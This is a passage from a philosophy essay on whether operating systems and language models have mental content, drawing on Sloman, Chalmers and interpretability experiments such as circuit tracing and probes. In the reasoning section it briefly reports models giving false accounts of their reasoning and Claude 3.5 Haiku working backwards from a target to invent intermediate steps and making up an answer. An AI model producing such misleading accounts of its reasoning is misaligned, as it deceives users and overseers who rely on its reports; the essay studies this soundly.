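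We can also ask why "as if" content works so well. If a lens shifts the image in one eye, the visual system registers the wrong displacement and the person misjudges the depth. We explain the person's mistake by the visual system's error. McDowell can say that the visual system only behaves as if it were in error, but he then has to explain what a real error would add.

### Sloman's cluster of capacities

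Sloman thinks looking for a single test is a mistake. On his view, words like "understanding", "emotion" and "consciousness" each refer to a loose cluster of capacities, and no set of them is necessary or sufficient. A healthy adult has all the capacities involved in understanding language, and someone with severe brain damage may have none. A stroke patient may have lost some and kept others, and there may be no correct answer to whether that patient still understands language. Sloman compares this with arguing over whether a circle is an ellipse. Mathematicians find it useful to call a circle an ellipse and wheel-makers don't, but they agree about the shape.

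He thinks the transition from things without minds to things with minds happens in discrete steps, not gradually. A program can't contain half of a conditional instruction, and evolution also works in separate steps. There are many small jumps between a bacterium and a person, but there is no principled way to choose one of them as the beginning of the mind.

Sloman would rather ask what a given architecture can do. We can't sensibly ask how many levels of file protection a computer provides if it has no file manager. Similarly, a newborn baby probably lacks the mechanisms needed to feel humiliated. People keep arguing about whether newborns feel pain, partly because they disagree about what would count as evidence. Sloman suggests defining different types of pain by the mechanisms they require, then finding out which of those mechanisms a newborn has.

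The table applies these tests to the examples:

| Question | Book | Thermostat | Operating system | Insect | Human early vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about anything? | Yes | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Is its content original? | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, for some records | Probably | Probably |
| Could its states become conscious? | No | No | Presumably not | Unknown | No |
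| Are its states open to awareness and general inference? | No | No | No | To limited inference at most | No |
| Does the content belong to a whole person or animal? | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| What can it do? | Store information | React to temperature | Keep records, use them and monitor itself | Perceive, learn and find food | Work out edges and depth |

The tests about consciousness, inference and whole animals give much the same results for early vision as for Linux. So anyone who uses them to show that Linux has no mental states must also say that the brain's comparison of the two eyes' images isn't mental. Searle accepts this, but many psychologists would find it strange, since such processes are a large part of what they study.

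We could count early vision as mental and exclude Linux by saying that an information process is mental if it contributes to a mind that already exists. This sensible rule also excludes genes and most of what the immune system does. But it makes early vision mental because of the person it belongs to, not because of its content. A machine's automatic processes could then be mental only if the machine had a mind for some other reason.

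### Whether this answers the question

A list of what an operating system can do may not satisfy someone who asks whether it has mental states, but Sloman is content with that kind of answer. He calls it a "pointless question" which definition of a mental term is the correct one. This attitude has good precedents. Biologists can explain how a virus enters a cell, copies itself and spreads without deciding whether it is alive, and they wouldn't learn anything new about viruses by deciding.

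However, loose concepts still have clear cases. "Furniture" has no exact boundary, but a cloud isn't furniture. Even if "mental" refers to a loose cluster of capacities, Linux might simply not count as mental. It has a few of those capacities, such as storing information and monitoring itself, but it can't imagine how things might go or want them to go differently.

Searle's objection is more serious, because he thinks that without the possibility of consciousness the other capacities aren't mental at all. Sloman can dissolve this disagreement only if consciousness is also a collection of capacities, as he believes it is. He asks us to imagine a "zombie", a creature that processes information exactly as we do but has no experiences. Once we have described all of its internal states and what they do, he says, we can no longer make sense of the claim that something is missing. Many philosophers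 think the claim does make sense, and Sloman does little to show that they are wrong. His way of dissolving the disagreement therefore depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

If Sloman is right, whether some arational processes in machines are mental depends on how we define "mental". They are mental under an undemanding definition, and a critic who chooses a stricter one isn't making a factual mistake. Defenders of mental processes in machines usually hope for a stronger conclusion, but this one doesn't affect the claim that such processes have content.

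### What remains for ethics

Sloman thinks that once we know exactly how a machine resembles a person, there is no further fact about whether it really has our kind of experience. He says we will still be tempted to point to our own pain and ask whether the machine really has *this*. He compares this with the mistake of someone before Einstein who points to a place in the air and asks, "Will my finger really be in *this* place in five minutes?" In that time the Earth travels about 9,000 kilometres around the Sun, so if you keep still, your finger will be in the same place relative to the room but far away relative to the Sun. There is no further fact about which of these is the real place. The remaining question about the machine, he says, is "ultimately an ethical question, not just a factual one". We have to decide how to treat such machines, "if they leave us any choice".

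This seems backwards. We usually want to know whether a dog is in pain to decide what to do, and if there were no fact about its pain, it is hard to see what should guide the decision. Sloman's 2002 paper describes two brain-damaged patients. One can still follow events but no longer cares about them, and the other cares but can't follow them. They may need different treatment, and their families face different choices, whether or not we say that either patient "understands". Facts about the architecture can guide these decisions, but we can't learn from them how much each capacity matters.

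Linux is an easy case, because nothing in it wants anything or minds what happens. Sloman said the same of the chess programs of his time, which didn't enjoy winning or get bored. Switching off the server may harm the shop and its customers, but it doesn't harm the scheduler. A machine with some of the mechanisms behind human suffering but not others would be a much harder case. People could agree about all of those mechanisms and still disagree about whether it was wrong to switch the machine off.

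## Neural networks and language models

Programmers designed the kernel's records and named their entries, but nobody designed or named the internal states of a language model. If one of those states is about Texas, this is not because an engineer labelled it "Texas". A language model is a network of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text.

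### How a model produces one token

A token is a word or part of a word. To continue "The capital of Texas is", the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another component changes the numbers at each position separately. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A simple formula turns the scores into probabilities:

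probability of a token = e^(its score / *T*) / the sum of e^(score / *T*) for all tokens

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens have a real chance, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The program picks a token at random with these probabilities, or always picks the top one if the temperature is zero. It then adds the token to the text, and the model calculates scores for the next one.

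Producing one token looks like an automatic process. The model goes through the same layers whether the text is "2 + 2 =" or half of a difficult proof, and it can't stop partway to check whether it has overlooked something. It does compare scores, but the scheduler does that too, and it is automatic.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming poems. After a line ending in "grab it", internal states for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found states for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

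Representing two possible endings and favouring one is part of what Sloman means by deliberation. But the experiment doesn't show that the model works out what each ending would lead to. The model may just produce the ending whose state is stronger. So a single pass through the layers can take account of what the model may write later, but it isn't clear that this involves weighing reasons for writing it.

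### Reasoning over many tokens

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps become part of the text it uses to calculate later tokens, so they can affect the answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to a person thinking out loud.

Suppose the shop replaces its monitor with a language model. The model reads an old timestamp and writes, "The payment program has probably stopped, so I should restart it." An engineer types that the disk has a fault and that payments are still arriving. The model then writes that the old timestamp is poor evidence and that it should leave the program alone. The engineer seems to have given the model a reason to change, which nobody could do with the scheduler.

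Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) disagree, arguing in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they think only by association. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may associate its smell with sickness and still feel sick at the smell after learning that the real cause was poison. Gottlieb and colleagues use this feature of association as a test. A mental transition is probably associative if repeated exposure or rewards and punishments can directly change it but reasons can't.

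Training seems to fit this description. A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until further training on ordinary text weakens the link, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food. In a later stage of training, people might give low scores to answers such as "That's a stupid question", which is more like training a dog with an unpleasant collar.

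How a model is trained doesn't establish much about how the trained model works. A child, for example, may learn long division by getting good and bad marks, and then do it by following a rule.

Conversation is a harder case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5, and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that a message in the conversation can't become the model's reason for acting, because acting for a reason requires believing it, a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and the weights don't change during a conversation.

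This argument sets too strict a standard for what counts as a reason. Some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories, but they can still follow an argument and change their minds in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgements active at a particular time, which would be in its current activity. Gottlieb and colleagues also count such judgements as thoughts, so they would have to explain why a judgement can't serve as a reason until it becomes a standing belief.

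More worryingly, the written steps may not produce the answer. Chalmers cites 2023 research in which models gave false accounts of why they answered as they did. Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the target is 20, this method gives an intermediate result of 4, whatever the earlier steps should have produced.

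We would call this bad reasoning in a person, and the written argument is bad whoever wrote it. But if the written steps did not produce the model's answer, refuting one of them may not change it. We can test this by altering a step and seeing whether the conclusion changes in a suitable way. Written reasoning is open to rational criticism to the extent that it passes this test.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes the more cautious view that language models have a "stochastic core", meaning that they generate text by chance, and only appear to reason from evidence to the best explanation. But chance can't be what prevents them from reasoning. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, and nobody thinks that this turns a model into a reasoner. A detective who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good explanations has also still reasoned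 about the evidence.

A language model produces each token in a single pass that can't revise its own result. If Sloman is right, human deliberation also consists of mechanisms that only react, so a single pass can be arational even though the argument it helps to produce can be judged good or bad.

### From Dallas to Austin

To use language models as evidence against the rationality requirement, we need to know whether a single pass contains states that are about anything. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

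Looking at individual units doesn't settle this, because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the network, using the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute has 30 million components called features. Many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas, and only a few are active at a time. Since the substitute doesn't copy the network perfectly, the researchers added corrections for each prompt. They then traced which features strengthened which others. "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

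This was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing the original model's activity:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.
- They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which "California" features became active. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

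The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, rather than just switching it off. Some replacements that weren't American states worked only when activated more strongly.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover a small fraction of what happens in the model. In the Dallas case, a shortcut to "Austin" operated alongside the two steps. Some agreement between the hypothesis and the experiments was guaranteed because the researchers held part of the network at the altered values, so they treat changes in the model's answers as the best evidence.

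The "California" features may be about California, or they may only be a tendency to say "Sacramento", which was the answer to the prompt they came from. The second interpretation is less likely given that suppressing the "capital" features changed the answer but left the "Texas" features largely as they were, so the "Texas" features aren't just a tendency to say "Austin". Like the state of the animal that can either eat an apple or throw it, they have different effects depending on what else is active. A stronger test would be to transplant the same "California" features into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model answered "Los Angeles", it would be hard to explain the features as only a tendency to say "Sacramento".

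The features might also be about the *word* "Texas" and not about the place. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the model's features respond to the same idea in several languages, which is evidence that not all of its states are tied to English words. The features could still be about how people write about things, rather than about the things themselves.

Knoll's test is whether we could list the relevant stimuli without saying what they are about. It may give us another reason to mention Texas. Many phrases could lead a reader to Texas, such as "the state containing Dallas", "the largest state on the Mexican border" and "the state south of Oklahoma". If all of these activate the same features, the simplest description of what they share is that they pick out Texas. A single pass can be automatic and still draw on almost anything in the text before it.

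### A mistake inside a single pass

Active "Texas" features are not correct or incorrect on their own, just as the word "Texas" is not true or false on its own. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, which could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We need to know how the concepts combine, and whether the system treats the result as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

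Chalmers describes early work on how models combine concepts into statements. Jiahai Feng and colleagues gave models short stories about people and places. They trained small programs, called probes, to detect names and countries in a model's internal activity, and another probe to detect which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". In the Dallas case, the rest of the prompt provides part of the combination, so we might interpret the model's internal state after the swap as "the state containing Dallas is California". That is false, but the researchers who made the swap introduced the error.

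Lindsey and colleagues also found a mistake that the model made without such help. In conversations, its features for being unable to answer are active by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, activate "known answer" features and suppress the default ones. In one case, the model recognized an author's name but couldn't recall any of the author's papers. The "known answer" features still suppressed the default ones, and the model made up an answer.

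Those features were right if they meant only that the name was familiar, but wrong if they meant that the model could answer. The frog example raised the same choice. Neander would favour the first reading if the features respond only to familiarity. Millikan would favour the second, because the features allow the model to answer, which works only if it has an answer to give. Shea's theory also supports the second reading if feedback in training stabilized the features because they led to correct answers. On the second reading, the model misrepresented its own knowledge during a pass in which it drew no bad conclusion from evidence.

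### Looking for beliefs with probes

Some researchers have looked for something closer to belief. They give a model many true and false sentences and train a probe to tell the two apart using only the model's internal activity. If the probe also works on new sentences, the model may represent the difference between truth and falsehood.

Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* why this is hard to establish. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tried it on sentences containing "not". Later studies of larger models had more success, though one found two separate patterns associated with truth where earlier work had looked for one. A probe that seems to detect truth might also be detecting what most experts believe, since the two nearly always coincide for ordinary facts. Researchers could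 test for this by including true statements that most experts once rejected, but they would then have to rule out the next alternative explanation.

Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The acceptance guides what the lawyer says in court, but not what the lawyer says at dinner. According to Friedman and Duede, we tell the two apart by changing the situation and seeing what changes with it, so researchers need to study behaviour in many contexts as well as internal states.

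This is a good objection to the claim that a probe alone can find beliefs, but a much weaker one to the claim that it can find content, because the lawyer's acceptance is about the client's innocence just as a belief would be. The worry about expert opinion is different because it concerns what the state is about.

Researchers can improve on probes by changing a network's internal state and observing how its output changes. A team led by Kenneth Li trained a network on sequences of moves in Othello without showing it the board. Their probes recovered which squares held black or white pieces. The team then changed the internal state for one square from black to white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. As Chalmers says, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Friedman and Duede add that probes for "black" and "white" give very different results from probes for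 "mine" and "yours", which suggests that researchers can easily mistake their own concepts for the network's.

### Whether a chatbot has beliefs

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) apply the rationality requirement to ChatGPT in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, but that if ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it doesn't think. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, one of Stoljar and Zhang's reasons is that ChatGPT's premises would be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world.

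The experiments on Texas and Othello weaken that reason somewhat. Gottlieb and colleagues also reject the general premise, arguing that a pupil who makes an incorrect inference in a maths test has still made an inference, and is therefore thinking. A model that made only bad inferences would still think, but irrationally. Davidson would answer that if all of a creature's inferences were bad, we couldn't say what its premises were. That answer depends on his account of content, so it can't be used to support that account.

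Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman keep a link with rationality but reach the opposite conclusion about chatbots. As interpretationists, they think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that such an explanation has to treat the system as a more or less rational agent, as Dennett's intentional stance does, so being predictable isn't enough. If a chatbot fixes code, shortens letters and suggests recipes on request, a desire to help and certain beliefs about what would help would explain all three.

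Goldstein and Lederman call their view "objective interpretationism". In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they belong to the best theory of the geological data. Beliefs likewise exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. Unlike Dennett's early view, this doesn't make beliefs depend on an observer, since plates moved long before there were geologists. Goldstein adds that the best theory need not mention structured internal representations.

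That last claim is the weakest part of the view. Geologists consider more than the movements they can see on the surface, and they would change their theory if they drilled down and found no plates. Sloman's example of a programmer who stores answers in a huge table raises the same problem, because the best theory of the program's behaviour might mention beliefs even though the best theory of the program itself wouldn't.

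Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a rival view on which language models are like printing presses, so that new text from a model gets its meaning from the human text behind it. This works well for familiar words but less well when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose a model creates a file, calls it "marlow-3" and later warns the user not to delete marlow-3. Nobody had used the name for that file before. Interpretationists can say that the model intended to refer to the file. Someone who relies on internal states could instead look for a state that connects the name with the file, as the kernel connects 4711 with a process.

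Chalmers takes this inward approach. He wants researchers to build a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as it works. A chess program's log might record that it aims to win, that it is 80% confident a queen move will win, and that it therefore aims to make that move. To decide what a state is about, he looks at what information it carries and how the system uses it. He thinks some link between beliefs, desires and action is probably part of what beliefs and desires are, but he also describes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind and that even a thermostat can have.

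Goldstein and Levinstein also begin with internal states in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models have representations according to several theories of content. They leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to ascribe beliefs and desires to them.

| Position | Main evidence | Role of rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Stoljar and Zhang | Responses to evidence | Required for thinking |
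| Goldstein and Lederman | Behaviour | Required, to some degree, for belief and desire |
| Chalmers | Internal states and their use | A little for belief and desire, none for generalized attitudes |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Internal states, then dispositions to act | None for representation |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | What can change a mental transition | None for thinking |

The two methods aren't entirely separate. Friedman and Duede list four conditions that other philosophers have proposed for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should usually be true when we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across many subjects, and guide what the system does. The second condition is a mild version of the rationality requirement, so people who look inside a model for beliefs may still rely on rationality, though people who look only for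 content need not. Searle would reject both methods, since he thinks that running a program can't produce original content.

### Answers that shift with the wording

Suppose a chatbot says yes when one person asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and yes when another asks whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. A sceptic may conclude that it has no beliefs about the rivers, or that nothing in it is about rivers.

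Some inconsistency comes only from the random choice of tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 40%, it will contradict itself 48% of the time when asked the same question twice in separate conversations (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though its internal states could be exactly the same each time. This isn't evidence against content or belief, since a person who was 60% confident might also guess differently on different days. Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of variation.

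Differences in a model's answers that come from the wording of the question are more serious. Chalmers suggests that a model has a true belief if it keeps giving the same right answer, and a false belief if it keeps giving the same wrong one. If its answer depends on how we ask, it seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief. Such cases may resemble what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. For example, someone may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent and yet be surprised whenever a black student makes a clever remark.

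A 2022 experiment on GPT-J, a much older model, shows how a state can fall short of belief. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But according to Chalmers, later tests found that a model edited this way didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could use the belief in both directions. The altered state made several answers fit the false claim, but it was too isolated to be much of a belief.

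Goldstein and Lederman have a different answer to inconsistency. They think each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so two conversations that give different answers about the rivers are like two people who disagree. This explains chatbots that play different characters, but it doesn't help when the answer changes with the wording inside one conversation. And if rephrasing a question is enough to produce an agent with the opposite belief, ascribing beliefs no longer helps us much to predict the next conversation, which by the interpretationist's own standard is a reason to doubt that the agents have those beliefs.

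Inconsistency therefore counts against belief to a degree that depends on how often the answers shift and whether the differences in wording are relevant to the question. Old measurements are a poor guide to how often current models' answers shift. People also give different answers to differently worded questions, and we usually conclude that their beliefs are weak or divided, not that they have none.

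Inconsistency is much harder to use as an argument against content. The state that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to invent an answer could be wrong on that occasion whatever the model said in other conversations. But we also can't conclude that answers have content because they contradict each other. The two sides of a coin marked "yes" and "no" contradict each other too, but only because of what we wrote on them.

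Shifting answers can show that we have chosen the wrong content. If the "Texas" features were active when a prompt named Texas in English but never when it did so in French, we should say they were about an English word. If they were active for both but sometimes failed to affect the answer, we could keep the content we chose and look for what stopped them. An interpretationist who sees only the answers can't easily tell these two cases apart, but someone who can change the features has a way to find out.
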